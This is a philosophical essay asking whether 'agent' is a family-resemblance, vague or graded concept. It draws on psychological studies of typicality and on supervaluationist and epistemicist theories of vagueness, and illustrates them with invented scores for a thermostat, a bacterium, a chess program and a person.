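Longworth and Scarantino observe that "a disjunction of precise concepts is itself precise". Since they agree with Gaut that art has borderline cases, they have to add a separate clause to their theory, on which it is partly indeterminate which combinations of features are enough. Robert Stecker's disjunctive theory of art has no such clause, since he maintains that his conditions are determinately sufficient. Longworth and Scarantino object that Stecker's theory therefore doesn't fit art, but they don't suggest that a cluster with sharp boundaries is incoherent.

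A disjunctive definition only makes sense if all its alternatives belong to a single sense of the word. In *Practice-centered pluralism and a disjunctive theory of art*, Hazelwood (2021) builds a definition of art out of several rival theories, by analogy with biologists' use of several species concepts. Magnus and Mag Uidhir, in *Art concept pluralism undermines the definitional project*, like the analogy but reply that it doesn't support a disjunctive definition. The same concern applies to agency. One reader of Beard's post commented that "agent" has different senses in ethics, finance, psychology and AI, and that something can be an agent in two of these senses but not in a third. Joining the senses with "or" would be like defining a bat as a flying mammal or a wooden club. Some of the variety that makes the family-resemblance view attractive probably comes only from the word's ambiguity.

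### Vague words that do have a common feature

A word can also be vague without being a family-resemblance word. Ben-Yami's example is colour. Some shades fall between red and orange, and the samples we use to explain the two words don't settle which applies. But red things are all alike in one respect, their colour, rather than being linked by a network of different similarities.

A word can be vague even if it has a traditional definition, one that gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the word to apply. For example, if a bachelor is an unmarried adult man, then "bachelor" has borderline cases because "adult" does. Earl (2010) argues in *Vague Analysis* that every general theory of vagueness is compatible with the claim that all complex concepts have traditional definitions.

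Agency could easily have a traditional definition and still have borderline cases. Barandiaran and colleagues define minimal agency in the traditional way, but viruses, which rely on the metabolism of the cells they infect, may be borderline cases under that definition. Someone could therefore reject Millgram's view entirely and still believe that agency has no sharp boundary.

### What would make "agent" vague?

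To get from family resemblance to vagueness we need an extra ingredient, and there are at least three candidates.

One is *combination vagueness*, an idea associated with the philosophers Arthur Burks and William Alston. A word has combination vagueness if it is unsettled which features count, how much each counts, or how many are needed. Suppose that "agent" means anything that passes *enough* of our three tests, and that nothing settles whether "enough" means two or all three. The person is then clearly an agent, and the thermostat and the bacterium clearly aren't, but the chess program is a borderline case. More measurement wouldn't help, because we already know all the program's scores. Longworth and Scarantino add this kind of vagueness to their theory of art.

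The features themselves may instead be vague. Suppose we keep the rule that two passes are enough, but nothing settles whether the pass mark for flexibility is 0.4 or 0.5. Now the chess program is clearly an agent and the bacterium is the borderline case, because its flexibility of 0.4 may or may not give it a second pass. "Tall" is vague in the same way, and this kind of vagueness affects traditional definitions as much as clusters.

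In *Modeling Gender as a Multidimensional Sorites Paradox*, Collins (2021) distinguishes these features in another disputed category, gender. Collins describes gender as multifaceted, because a vast number of characteristics are relevant to it, and indeterminate, because many people don't fit neatly into the accepted categories. A sorites paradox with many dimensions requires both features.

The remaining candidate is *open texture*, Friedrich Waismann's name for the fact that our rules for using a word don't cover kinds of case that nobody had foreseen. Wittgenstein gives the example of tennis, which has no rule about how high you may throw the ball when you serve, because the question has never mattered and not because the permitted height is vague. Ben-Yami argues that complex numbers were similar when mathematicians invented them. They were something new, rather than something on a fuzzy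 border between numbers and other things, and people had to decide whether to extend the word "number" to cover them.

Waismann argued that more accurate rules can remove ordinary vagueness but not open texture, because no set of rules can anticipate everything. Even the two-of-three rule is sharp only for systems to which the three scores apply, and AI may already have produced cases where it is hard to know how to apply them. Beard describes systems that predict text and, in doing so, simulate characters who seem to have aims of their own. Such a character might pursue a goal consistently, even though the underlying program will play an entirely different character in the next conversation. It is unclear whether the character or the program should then get the score for persistence, since until recently nobody who used the word "agent" had any reason to decide.

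An unforeseen case like this becomes a borderline case, but concepts that aren't based on family resemblance can have open texture too. Ben-Yami notes that "grandmother" is traditionally defined as the mother of a parent, but that "mother" itself became uncertain once one woman could carry a child that grew from another woman's egg.

Walden thinks human agency is indeterminate for a deeper reason, which is that it is *essentially contested*. W. B. Gallie introduced this term in 1956 for concepts, such as art, that are by nature open to continuing debate. An artist tries to do something new but needs an audience that can recognise the result as art. Similarly, people invent new ways of living and depend on others to recognise and cooperate with them. Since there is no limit in principle to what people might invent, the debate over what agency involves never ends.

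Walden says that this indeterminacy goes beyond borderline cases, and contrasts it with the indeterminacy of family-resemblance concepts, which is only "an incidental feature" of them. So even Walden, who believes that the nature of agency can never be settled, doesn't derive this from family resemblance. Walden's argument is also about creatures that can choose how to live and that care whether others recognise their choices, so it can't show whether "agent" is vague when we apply it to bacteria and thermostats.

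### What would make agency graded?

If the rules for what counts as an agent are unsettled, some cases will be borderline, but it doesn't follow that some systems have more agency than others. To show that agency comes in degrees, we would need a way to rank systems by their features and a reason to think that a higher rank means more agency rather than just more of the features.

We could count the passes, which would put the person first with three, the chess program second with two, and the bacterium and the thermostat joint last with one each. But we could equally well rank each system by its best score, which would tie the chess program with the person at 0.9. The overlapping similarities are the same either way, so we can't use them to choose between the rankings.

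Resemblance comes in degrees, and people may be the clearest examples of agents. But to measure a thing's agency by how closely it resembles a person, we would have to say which resemblances matter and how much, which is the same choice as before. Everything resembles everything else in some way. Longworth and Scarantino borrow Noël Carroll's example of an alien carburettor, which resembles Rodin's *Gates of Hell* at least in being a material object. In most respects a human corpse resembles a living person far more closely than a chess program does, but it has no agency at all.

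Family resemblance doesn't suggest that membership in a family comes in degrees. Olson imagines a line of mothers and daughters in which each daughter looks like her mother, though not always in the same ways. After several generations, a woman may look nothing like her great-great-great-grandmother, but she is no less a member of the family.

Differences in typicality among agents don't show that agency comes in degrees either, since a typical bird isn't more of a bird than an atypical one. Psychologists have measured such differences in experiments, but Ben-Yami doesn't accept them as a sign that a concept is a family-resemblance concept. Some even numbers are more typical than others too, although "even number" has a traditional definition. The test for a family-resemblance concept is whether we have to use examples to explain what the word means.

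### Aren't real family-resemblance concepts vague?

A defender of the argument can accept all of this and reply that the two-of-three rule is artificial. The family-resemblance concepts that people actually use are nearly always vague, so if "agent" is one of them, it is probably vague too.

Ben-Yami accepts that family-resemblance concepts are typically vague. Timothy Williamson goes further, writing that they seem "positively to invite" sorites paradoxes. As Olson explains, Williamson worries that if we can call anything a game when it is sufficiently like existing games, we can keep extending the word until it covers nuclear war. The same could happen with "agent". A thermostat is a bit like a bacterium, a float valve is a bit like a thermostat, and a marble in a bowl is a bit like a float valve.

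Williamson tentatively suggests that this does not happen in practice because "non-game" also spreads by resemblance. Similarly, Ben-Yami says that we introduce "game" and "war" as contrasting words, so each limits the other. "Agent" contrasts with words such as "tool" and "mechanism". A thermostat resembles a bacterium because it corrects for disturbances, but it also resembles a light switch because it is a device on the wall that turns something on and off. We therefore have some reason to call it an agent and some reason not to, and neither seems decisive, which is almost exactly how Ben-Yami defines a borderline case.

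I think this makes it likely that "agent", as people ordinarily use it, is vague. The evidence, though, is that nobody has settled which resemblances count or how much resemblance is enough, not that "agent" is a family-resemblance word. "Tall" is also vague, because nobody has settled how much height is enough, and it isn't a family-resemblance word. People could also settle what counts as an agent without discovering a feature that all agents share, as mathematicians could for numbers. For example, a law regulating artificial agents might just list the combinations of abilities it covers.

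The reply also doesn't support the claim that agency comes in degrees. "Game" is the standard example of a family-resemblance concept, and it has no sharp boundary, but few people would say that poker is more of a game than solitaire.

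## Do people's graded judgements show that membership comes in degrees?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people how good an example of a category something is, and the answers nearly always come in degrees. People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and a chair as a better example of furniture than a telephone. Those who think concepts like agency are graded often cite this research. The main experiments didn't ask about agents, but if the method shows that being a bird comes in degrees, it could presumably show the same for being an agent. However, one thing can be a better example of a category than another without belonging to it to a greater degree.

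### Shared features and good examples

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, based an experiment on Wittgenstein's idea. They took six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and chose 20 items from each. Each of 400 students listed the features of six items, one from each category, with a minute and a half per item. Rosch and Mervis scored each feature by the number of items in the category that had it, then added up the scores of each item's features. An item got a high score if it shared many features with the rest of its category.

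Other people had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category. The two rankings matched closely, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons (1 would be a perfect match). Four of the categories had just one feature common to all 20 items, and two had none. The feature common to all the fruit, "you eat it", also applies to other foods, such as bread.

The five most typical vehicles had 36 features in common, while the five least typical had only two. Rosch and Mervis thought people might feel sure that the members of a category have a lot in common because they think of the best examples. Someone who thinks only of people when asked about agents could easily make the same mistake.

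This is good evidence that many everyday categories have a family-resemblance structure, but not that membership comes in degrees. In a later experiment, Rosch and Mervis used pictures of cars, chairs, lamps and other familiar objects. All the members of each category had many features in common, yet people still rated some pictures as better examples than others. The lowest rating meant that a picture fits the category very poorly "or is not a member at all". So people could give the same rating to an odd-looking chair and to something that wasn't a chair.

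### Some odd numbers are better than others

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tried the same methods on categories that seem to have exact definitions: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. People gave graded ratings to these as well, rating 2 as a more typical even number than 34, for instance. They were also quicker to confirm that typical examples belonged to a category, which psychologists had treated as another sign of family resemblance.

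To check whether these people wrongly believed that being odd comes in degrees, Armstrong and her colleagues asked a new group whether membership of each category was a matter of degree, and then had them do the rating task. The participants said that categories like odd number were well defined, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

This result shows that "A is a better example of an X than B" doesn't imply "A is more of an X than B". With numbers, people accept the first and rightly reject the second. The ratings therefore can't show by themselves that membership is graded, because people give graded ratings even when it isn't. Membership of categories like "fruit" or "agent" might still be graded, but showing this would require other evidence.

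### Disagreements and changes of mind

A simple alternative is to ask people whether something belongs to a category, yes or no, and see how consistent their answers are. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students about 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and repeated the questions in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. Nearly everyone agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. But for items of middling typicality, such as bookends, the students disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers.

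McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries. Their results support this claim about vagueness better than they support degrees of membership. If half the students call bookends furniture, the students may disagree about what counts as furniture, so it doesn't follow that bookends are half furniture.

*Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) reports that the students disagreed with each other more than with their own earlier answers. So part of the spread came from stable differences between people, who may have had different standards or different senses of the word in mind. For example, two people who disagree about whether chess is a sport may each have a sharp definition, if one counts any competitive activity that requires skill and has a governing body, and the other also requires physical exertion.

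In *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, Kalish (1992) tried to ask about membership more directly. In the first of two studies, 19 students rated how typical each item was of its category, and then how far it was a member. The scale had an absolute answer at each end, such as "is completely a bird", and seven steps in between. Kalish chose atypical items and included "female" for comparison, as a category that ought to be all-or-nothing.

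About 80% of the membership answers for "female" were absolute, compared with only 46% of the typicality answers, so the students could tell the questions apart to some extent. They gave significantly more graded membership answers for animals and artefacts. But about 40% of their membership answers for penguins as birds were graded, compared with fewer than 10% for hummingbirds. A penguin is fully a bird, so some students were probably still thinking about typicality. Kalish acknowledged this possibility.

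In the second study, Kalish used disputes instead of rating scales. In one, John and Jane come across a strange animal, and John says it is a bird while Jane says it isn't. Kalish asked 20 other students whether one of them must be wrong or whether they could disagree even if they knew all the facts. The students accepted very few such disagreements about exactly defined categories, such as even number, and many about words such as "tall" and "friendly". They accepted significantly more disagreements about animals and artefacts than about the defined categories. For example, 42% of students accepted a disagreement about whether something was a lizard, and 20% about whether it was a dog.

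Kalish took this as a sign that membership may be graded, but it is a better test of vagueness. A dispute that no facts can settle suggests a borderline case, whether or not membership comes in degrees. The test can also pick up ambiguity. In pilot work, many students who allowed disagreements about animals explained that the people disagreeing might be using different criteria.

### One scale or two?

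If typicality and membership can vary separately, they may have different sources, as Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1997. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are fully birds. Osherson and Smith also argued that typicality has no upper limit, whereas membership can't go higher than complete. A perfect red apple is an even better example of a red apple than of an apple, and if it is also round and shiny, it is a better example still of a round, shiny, red apple.

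Kamp and Partee had reached a similar conclusion in 1995 by a different route. They suggested that something's degree of membership is the proportion of *sharpenings* (admissible ways of making a vague word exact) on which the word applies to it. Suppose the threshold for "tall" could reasonably go anywhere between 170 and 180 cm. A man of 172 cm is tall on a fifth of the sharpenings, so his degree of membership is 0.2. Everyone above 180 cm gets 1, however tall they are, so the method can't explain why some clear members are more typical than others.

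Hampton replied that two measures can behave differently and still come from one scale. A teacher can use the same exam marks to rank students and to decide who passes. Likewise, two notes at the top of a piano are both clearly high, though one is higher, and both facts depend on their pitch.

Hampton also found a gap in Kamp and Partee's account. Their method needs a ranking of candidates, so that no sharpening counts a shorter man as tall and a taller one as not tall. The ranking is obvious for height, but it is less obvious what makes a tomato a better candidate for being a fruit than a pumpkin. Hampton thinks it can only be similarity to typical fruit, which is what typicality measures.

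### Hampton's threshold model

Hampton's model works as follows:

1. We compare an item with our idea of the category and arrive at a similarity, S.
2. Typicality rises with S all the way up the scale.
3. We call the item a member if S is above a threshold.
4. The threshold varies between people, occasions and contexts. So do our ideas of the item and of the category.
5. The degree of membership, M, depends on how much of this variation would put the item above the threshold.

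Hampton gives a formula for M as an illustration. Let S_L be the lowest point the threshold ever reaches, S_H the highest, and S_T the point halfway between them. Then:

- M = 0 if S is at or below S_L.
- M = 2[(S − S_L)/(S_H − S_L)]² if S is between S_L and S_T.
- M = 1 − 2[(S_H − S)/(S_H − S_L)]² if S is between S_T and S_H.
- M = 1 if S is at or above S_H.

Suppose the threshold for "sport" varies between 40 and 60 on a scale of 100. With some invented similarities, the formula gives these results:

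| Activity | Similarity to a typical sport | Degree of membership |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 95 | 1 |
| Archery | 75 | 1 |
| Chess | 52 | 0.68 |
| Hopscotch | 45 | 0.125 |
| Sunbathing | 10 | 0 |

Football is a more typical sport than archery, but both are fully sports, so the model can accommodate Osherson and Smith's example of the robin and the penguin. The curve also flattens as it approaches 0 and 1, so there is no sudden jump between clear and borderline cases.

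Hampton says that in any single act of classification, the threshold and everything else are fixed, so chess is either above the threshold or below it. In the simplest case, where only the threshold varies, the figure of 0.68 for chess means that the threshold falls below chess's score of 52 on 68% of occasions, not that chess has 68% of what it takes to be a sport. If everyone settled on a threshold of 50, chess would simply be a sport, and football would still be more typical than archery.

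The model gives graded typicality whether or not there are degrees of membership, and any degrees of membership come from an unsettled threshold. Applied to "agent", it would explain how some systems could be better examples than others and why people disagree about the ones in the middle, but it wouldn't show that any system had more agency than another.

Hampton warns against inferring the degree of membership, M, directly from survey results. If 60% of people say that chess is a sport, every respondent may be unsure, or 60% may be firmly convinced that it is and the rest firmly convinced that it isn't. A varying threshold also doesn't explain why one person, in one context, might want to say that a tomato is a fruit "to some extent, but not fully". Hampton suggests that such a person knows how other people use the word and can tell that they don't agree.

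In *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories*, Hampton (1998) reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's results for 482 items in 17 categories. Typicality accounted for about 86% of the variation in how often people said an item belonged to its category, but 36 items fit this pattern poorly. For example, people were less willing to call whales and other sea mammals fish than their typicality ratings would predict, probably because these animals look like fish but aren't. "Agent" could have many such exceptions. A puppet looks far more like a typical agent than a bacterium does, but it can't steer anything.

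### Predicting how blue something is

Hampton's formula doesn't predict where the borderline region begins and ends. In *Measuring Graded Membership* (2017), Douven, Wenmackers and colleagues predicted these limits for colours by combining Kamp and Partee's sharpenings with a map of colour space. The map has three dimensions, and its designers tried to make equal distances correspond to equal differences in how colours look.

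Douven and colleagues first had to locate typical blue and green on the map. In one experiment, 252 people clicked on typical shades in a wide range of images. In a second, 290 people picked the most typical shades from a shortlist. The answers gave one region for typical blues and another for typical greens.

To make one sharpening, the researchers picked a point from each region and counted every shade as blue if it was closer to the blue point than to the green one. They did this for a million pairs of points. A shade's predicted degree of blueness was the proportion of pairs on which it came out blue. In one series of 14 patches running from blue to green, the first eight scored 1.00 to two decimal places, and the next four scored 0.89, 0.57, 0.18 and 0.03.

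The 290 people then classified patches from three such series as blue or green, and the proportion who said "blue" served as the observed degree. The table shows where the curve crossed the halfway mark in each series.

| Series | Predicted halfway point (patch number) | Observed halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 8.3 |

The predictions for each series fitted that series better than they fitted either of the others, even though the first two lie close together in colour space. The fit is impressive because Douven and colleagues didn't adjust any parameters to achieve it. However, they averaged over many people, who were looking at different screens.

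But the observed degrees were again proportions of people giving yes-or-no answers. As Douven and colleagues point out, a consistent person would say "blue" up to some patch and "green" from then on. The smooth curve appears when we average over people who switch at different patches. In a third experiment, 254 people used a slider to show how blue or green each patch was, or where it lay between the two, for at least two of the three series. That comes closer to asking about degrees of membership, but the fit was generally worse. Douven and colleagues put this down partly to people's reluctance to use the ends of a scale. Someone who sets the slider halfway between green and blue may also only be describing the patch's shade, without thinking that it half belongs to the blue things.

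### Why agency is harder than colour

The colour experiments relied on a well-tested map of colours, and no comparable map exists for agency. Researchers agree that three dimensions are enough to describe a colour, and they can test the distances between shades by asking people which pairs look equally different. They haven't agreed on the dimensions of agency, let alone on how to weigh planning against persistence.

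The choice of weights matters even with our four invented systems. If flexibility, planning and persistence count equally, the chess program (at a distance of 0.81) is closer to the person than the bacterium is (0.95). If we double the weight of persistence, the bacterium (0.95) is closer than the chess program (1.07). Any prediction about whether people would more readily call the chess program or the bacterium an agent could therefore depend on weights that nobody knows how to choose.

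Researchers could map possible agents by how similar people judge them to be, as Rosch and Mervis did for furniture and fruit. In their maps, the most typical items were near the centre, but the dimensions were generally hard to interpret. A map of possible agents would show which systems seem alike to people, and the puppet might well be close to the person.

People's judgements also seem less orderly for categories with many dimensions. In an experiment Hampton reports on pairs of colours between blue and purple, people broke the expected order only eight times in nearly 6,000 trials. But in an unpublished study of borderline cases in categories like fruit, Hampton found that people's verdict on one item was effectively independent of their verdict on another. If "agent" works like "fruit", knowing that someone counts a chess program as an agent might tell us little about whether they would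 count a bacterium as one.

### How to test "agent"

A useful study of "agent" would have to test for typicality, degrees and vagueness separately, and include control words for which we already know the answer.

| What to ask | What it tests | Control |
|---|---|---|
| How good an example of an agent is this? | Typicality | "Odd number" should still get graded ratings |
| These are both clearly agents. Is one more of an agent, or are they equally agents? | Graded membership | Two odd numbers should come out equal |
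| Could two people who know all the facts and mean the same thing by "agent" disagree without either being wrong? | Vagueness | "Taller than 173 cm" should get a "no" |

The researchers would need to choose one meaning of "agent" in advance, such as a system that can steer outcomes towards a goal. Otherwise, some participants might be thinking of moral responsibility and others of thermostats. They would also have to describe each system fully, so that nobody hesitates for lack of information, and ask the same people the same questions again a few weeks later. That would help distinguish people with different but stable standards from people who can't decide.

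The researchers should also vary appearance and ability independently. They could put the same navigation program in a humanoid robot and in a plain box on wheels. If people call the humanoid a better example but say that both are equally agents, the two differ in typicality. The researchers could then improve the box's program so that it can get round more kinds of obstacle. If people say that the improved box is more of an agent, though both versions clearly are agents, that would be evidence that they treat membership as graded. To test for vagueness, the researchers would gradually make the program worse and see whether people reach a stage where they know exactly what the box can do and still think that nothing settles whether it is an agent.

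## Is there a fact about whether a borderline system is an agent?

Suppose we make the program in the box on wheels worse until nobody can say whether the box is an agent, even knowing exactly what it can do. Supervaluationists think there is no fact of the matter, because the meaning of "agent" leaves the question open. Epistemicists think there is a fact that nobody can know. On a third view, there is a fact, but it can change with our interests even if the box stays the same.

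### Making "agent" exact in several ways

Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. Fine invents a word, "nice", whose only rule is that every number above 15 is nice and every number below 13 is not. The rule doesn't cover 14. We could complete it by drawing a line somewhere in the gap, which would add to the meaning of "nice" without changing what the word already meant.

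Fine thinks ordinary vague words have gaps of this kind. A sharpening closes the gap completely, and it is *admissible* if it respects everything the meaning already settles. An admissible sharpening of "agent" must include the clear agents and exclude the clear non-agents. It also can't include one system while excluding another that has at least as much of every relevant feature.

To find out whether a sentence is true, we proceed as follows:

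1. Take all the admissible sharpenings.
2. Use ordinary logic to work out whether the sentence is true or false on each of them.
3. If it is true on all of them, it is *supertrue*, which for Fine is what being true amounts to. If it is false on all of them, it is false.
4. If it is true on some and false on others, it is neither true nor false. It falls into a *truth-value gap*.

On one view, we don't need to settle exactly what a word means when every way of making it exact would give the same answer.

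To apply this to our four systems, suppose there are two admissible ways to weigh flexibility, planning and persistence: equally, or with persistence counting double (weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5). Suppose also that a system is an agent if it reaches the threshold, and that the admissible thresholds are 0.5 and 0.6. Pairing each weighting with each threshold gives four sharpenings.

| Weights | Threshold | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program | Person |
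|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | No (0.30) | No (0.433) | **Yes** (0.533) | **Yes** (0.9) |
| Equal | 0.6 | No (0.30) | No (0.433) | No (0.533) | **Yes** (0.9) |
| Persistence double | 0.5 | No (0.425) | **Yes** (0.525) | No (0.45) | **Yes** (0.9) |
| Persistence double | 0.6 | No (0.425) | No (0.525) | No (0.45) | **Yes** (0.9) |

"The person is an agent" is true because the person is an agent on all four sharpenings, and "the thermostat is an agent" is false because the thermostat is an agent on none of them. The bacterium is an agent on exactly one sharpening, as is the chess program, so both are borderline cases.

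For a supervaluationist, then, there is no fact about whether the bacterium is an agent. If biologists agreed to count persistence double and set the threshold at 0.5, the bacterium would be an agent in their new, exact sense, but they would not have discovered anything new about it.

### Truths that link borderline cases

Fine argues that we can't give borderline sentences a third value, "indefinite", and work out the value of longer sentences from the values of their parts. Imagine a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both. Both sentences join two indefinite parts with "and", so the values of the parts don't determine the value of the whole.

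Fine calls such logical links between borderline cases *penumbral connections*, after the penumbra, the half-shadow at the edge of a full shadow. Some connect different words, such as "pink" and "red", while others connect different cases of one word. For example, if a borderline bald man is bald, so is anyone with less hair. Such links can also hold where there is nothing as easy to count as hairs. One of Fine's examples is that if ceremonies are games, so are rituals.

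One of the penumbral connections in our table is between the bacterium and the chess program. On each of the four sharpenings, at most one of them is an agent, so "The bacterium and the chess program are both agents" is false on all four. At least one of them is therefore not an agent, although it isn't settled which.

"If the thermostat is an agent, so is the bacterium" is supertrue, partly for the trivial reason that the thermostat is never an agent, and in standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. "If the thermostat is an agent, so is a brick" is supertrue for the same reason. But there is a better reason for the sentence about the bacterium, which is that the bacterium scores at least as high as the thermostat on all three features, so no weighting could put the thermostat ahead.

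The most surprising example is "some score is the lowest that makes something an agent". This is supertrue because every sharpening has a threshold, even though no particular score is the lowest on every sharpening. The lowest score is 0.5 on two of the four sharpenings and 0.6 on the other two.

This is also how Fine solves the sorites paradox. In our row of 10,000 systems from the person to the thermostat, every sharpening makes some system the last agent. So it is false that every agent's neighbour is also an agent. But which system is last depends on the sharpening, so the boundary doesn't definitely fall between any particular pair of neighbours.

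### Can something be true without a true example?

Many people find this hard to accept. If there is a last agent in the row, surely some particular system is the last agent. Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, objects that when we accept that something of a certain kind exists, we expect the question "which one?" to have a correct answer. Supervaluationists take great care to preserve our intuitions about penumbral connections, so why do they give this one less weight? (Graff later published as Delia Graff Fara.)

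Fine's view has a similar problem with "either the bacterium is an agent or it isn't", which is supertrue although neither half is. In reply, Fine compares vagueness to ambiguity. Suppose John has gone fishing, and someone says, "Either John went to the bank or he didn't." This is true whether "bank" means a riverbank or a place that keeps money, but each half is true on only one of these meanings, because John went to a riverbank and not to a place that keeps money.

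The comparison helps, but critics reply that we normally expect a speaker to choose a meaning before we assess what they said. Perhaps an ambiguous sentence isn't true yet, and we can say only that it would be true whichever meaning the speaker chose. Fine also admits that we understand ambiguous and vague sentences differently. He compares an ambiguous sentence to several pictures on top of one another, and a vague sentence to one unfinished picture with notes in the margin for completing it.

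Another problem concerns the word "definitely". Fine keeps classical logic for sentences that don't contain it. But suppose we add it, and count something as definitely so if it is so on every admissible sharpening. If "the bacterium is an agent" were supertrue, "the bacterium is definitely an agent" would be too, so we can infer the second sentence from the first. In classical logic, we could then conclude that *if* the bacterium is an agent, it is definitely an agent. But this conditional isn't supertrue, because it is false on the one sharpening that makes the bacterium an agent. The bacterium isn't an agent on the other three, so it isn't definitely an agent.

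The same sharpening is a problem for the principle that "the bacterium is an agent" is true if and only if the bacterium is an agent, because under it the bacterium is an agent but the sentence isn't supertrue. Fine responds by recognising a looser notion of truth that satisfies the principle and is exactly as vague as the sentence it applies to. Ordinary truth is then *definite* truth in this looser sense.

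This makes supervaluation awkward to state, though not incoherent. Someone who calls agency vague will probably want to deny that there is a last agent in the row. Supervaluationists have to accept that there is one, and express the vagueness by adding that no system is definitely the last.

### Which sharpenings are admissible?

We assumed without argument that 0.5 and 0.6 were the only admissible thresholds, but 0.4 might be admissible too. Adding it gives two more sharpenings, one for each weighting. With equal weights, the bacterium and the chess program now both count as agents. With persistence counting double, even the thermostat does, since it scores 0.425.

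So the thermostat is now a borderline case rather than a clear non-agent. It is also no longer supertrue that at most one of the bacterium and the chess program is an agent. It is still supertrue that if the thermostat is an agent, so is the bacterium, because every precisification that counts the thermostat as an agent also counts the bacterium as one.

Nothing seems to settle whether 0.4 is admissible, so nothing seems to settle whether the thermostat is a borderline case. This is *higher-order vagueness*, where there are borderline cases of being a borderline case. The approach replaced a sharp line between agents and non-agents with a gap, but the gap seems to need sharp edges of its own, which threatens to undermine the whole approach.

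Fine responds by applying the same method to collections of sharpenings, such as the original four or the enlarged set of six. If the meaning of "agent" allows either collection, it is indefinite whether the thermostat is a borderline case. The person is still definitely an agent, because they are one on every sharpening in both collections.

It may also be vague which collections are admissible, so we would need collections of collections, and so on. Fine sees no natural place to stop. Either the vagueness runs out at some level that we may not be able to identify, or it is itself vague which sharpenings are admissible. This matters less for the bacterium's case than for any attempt to draw up an exact list of borderline agents.

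### Wright's doubts

In *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, Wright argues that this problem comes from a mistaken picture of borderline cases. The picture comes partly from the familiar point that a middle category, such as "near-agent", wouldn't have sharp boundaries either. Michael Dummett's example was a new word, "eminence", for everything between a hill and a mountain.

The other source is that many series change smoothly. Suppose we define "pearl" so that natural pearls clearly count and plastic ones don't, but leave open whether artificial pearls with the right chemical make-up count. If we line up all three kinds, we can see exactly where the undecided cases begin and end. But we can't find a first borderline patch in a row of colour patches running from red to orange. One tempting explanation is that a zone of borderline cases separates red from orange, a further zone separates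 red from those borderline cases, and so on forever.

Wright argues that these zones can't remove every abrupt change from a finite series. Each zone has to contain at least one patch, and each new zone has to fit into a shorter stretch than the one before, so we eventually run out of patches and reach an abrupt change. The same would happen with our 10,000 systems.

The sorites paradox also comes back in a more technical form. Suppose we call something *absolutely* an agent if it is definitely an agent, definitely definitely an agent, and so on without end. The person surely qualifies and the thermostat doesn't, so we can ask where in the row the absolute agents stop. We can't soften this boundary by adding another level of borderline cases, because "absolutely" already includes every level.

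Wright therefore denies that borderline cases are a third kind of thing, in the way that purple is a third colour between red and blue. He thinks that when we call a case borderline, we mainly report that people struggle to reach a view about it or hold weak and unstable views, which he calls "a drying of the springs of opinion". "Near-agent" would lack sharp boundaries because we have no settled idea of what the word is supposed to pick out, rather than because it would pick out a kind of system with blurred boundaries.

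I find this persuasive as an account of what people do when they hesitate over a bacterium. Some vagueness remains, since "weak and unstable" isn't exact. Wright answers that calling something an agent is a judgement about the thing, while calling it borderline is a judgement about us, so there is no boundary between the two that could be blurred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of higher-order vagueness object that "borderline" behaves just like other vague words, and that we can construct a sorites argument for it.

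Wright's view doesn't give supervaluationists much support either. If borderline cases aren't a third kind of case, then claims about them don't fall into a gap between truth and falsehood.

Fine no longer defends supervaluation, and argues in a later paper that vagueness concerns a whole range of cases rather than any single case. On his view, we have to suspend judgement somewhere in the row of 10,000 systems, but there is no particular system about which we have to suspend it. It is therefore a mistake to ask whether the bacterium is a borderline agent without saying which range of cases we are considering it with.

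### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists think the line between red and not red is sharp, and that vagueness is our ignorance of where that line is. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright 1995) contrasts them with "indeterminists", who think vague words have something like a blurred region.

Timothy Williamson, the leading epistemicist, keeps classical logic and the principle that every statement is either true or false. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he explains our ignorance about borderline cases by how meaning depends on use. If people used "bald" very slightly differently, its meaning would change very slightly, and no speaker could tell the difference. Suppose Jack only just counts as bald. If people had used the word slightly more strictly, "Jack is bald" would have been false, even with the same amount of hair on his head. Knowledge requires safety from error, and anyone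 who calls Jack bald comes too close to being wrong to know that he is.

Suppose that our use of "agent" in fact gives the three features equal weight and sets the threshold at 0.43. The bacterium, with a score of 0.433, is then an agent. But if people had used the word slightly more strictly, the threshold would have been 0.44, and "the bacterium is an agent" would have been false. Someone who calls the bacterium an agent is therefore right only by luck, and so doesn't know that it is one.

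So either "the bacterium is an agent" or "the bacterium is not an agent" expresses a truth that we don't know. According to Dorr (2005) in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, Williamson thinks that anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to deny that the sentences are either true or false.

Epistemicists can keep our table of sharpenings but interpret it differently. According to *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order*, Williamson designed a formal framework for "definitely" that supervaluationists can use too. Supervaluationists hold that no row of the table is the correct one, while epistemicists hold that there is exactly one correct way to make "agent" exact and that the rows show some of the ways that, for all we know, might be correct. On this epistemicist reading, penumbral connections hold without special rules, and if there is a last agent in the row of 10,000 systems, some particular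 system is the last agent.

The obvious objection is that our loose, inconsistent use of words couldn't fix a boundary so exactly. Williamson compares the boundary to the weather months from now, which depends on so many small things that nobody can predict it. But *Vague So Untrue* argues that the facts that determine meaning don't single out one property as the meaning of "red", even if we add facts about causes and about which properties are most natural. "Agent" seems a harder case than "red" or "bald", because our use of it would have to fix the weights as well as the threshold. A conspicuous natural boundary nearby, such as a sudden jump in abilities, would help fix the word's meaning. But if agency is only a convenient summary of many different facts, as Beard thinks, there may be no such boundary.

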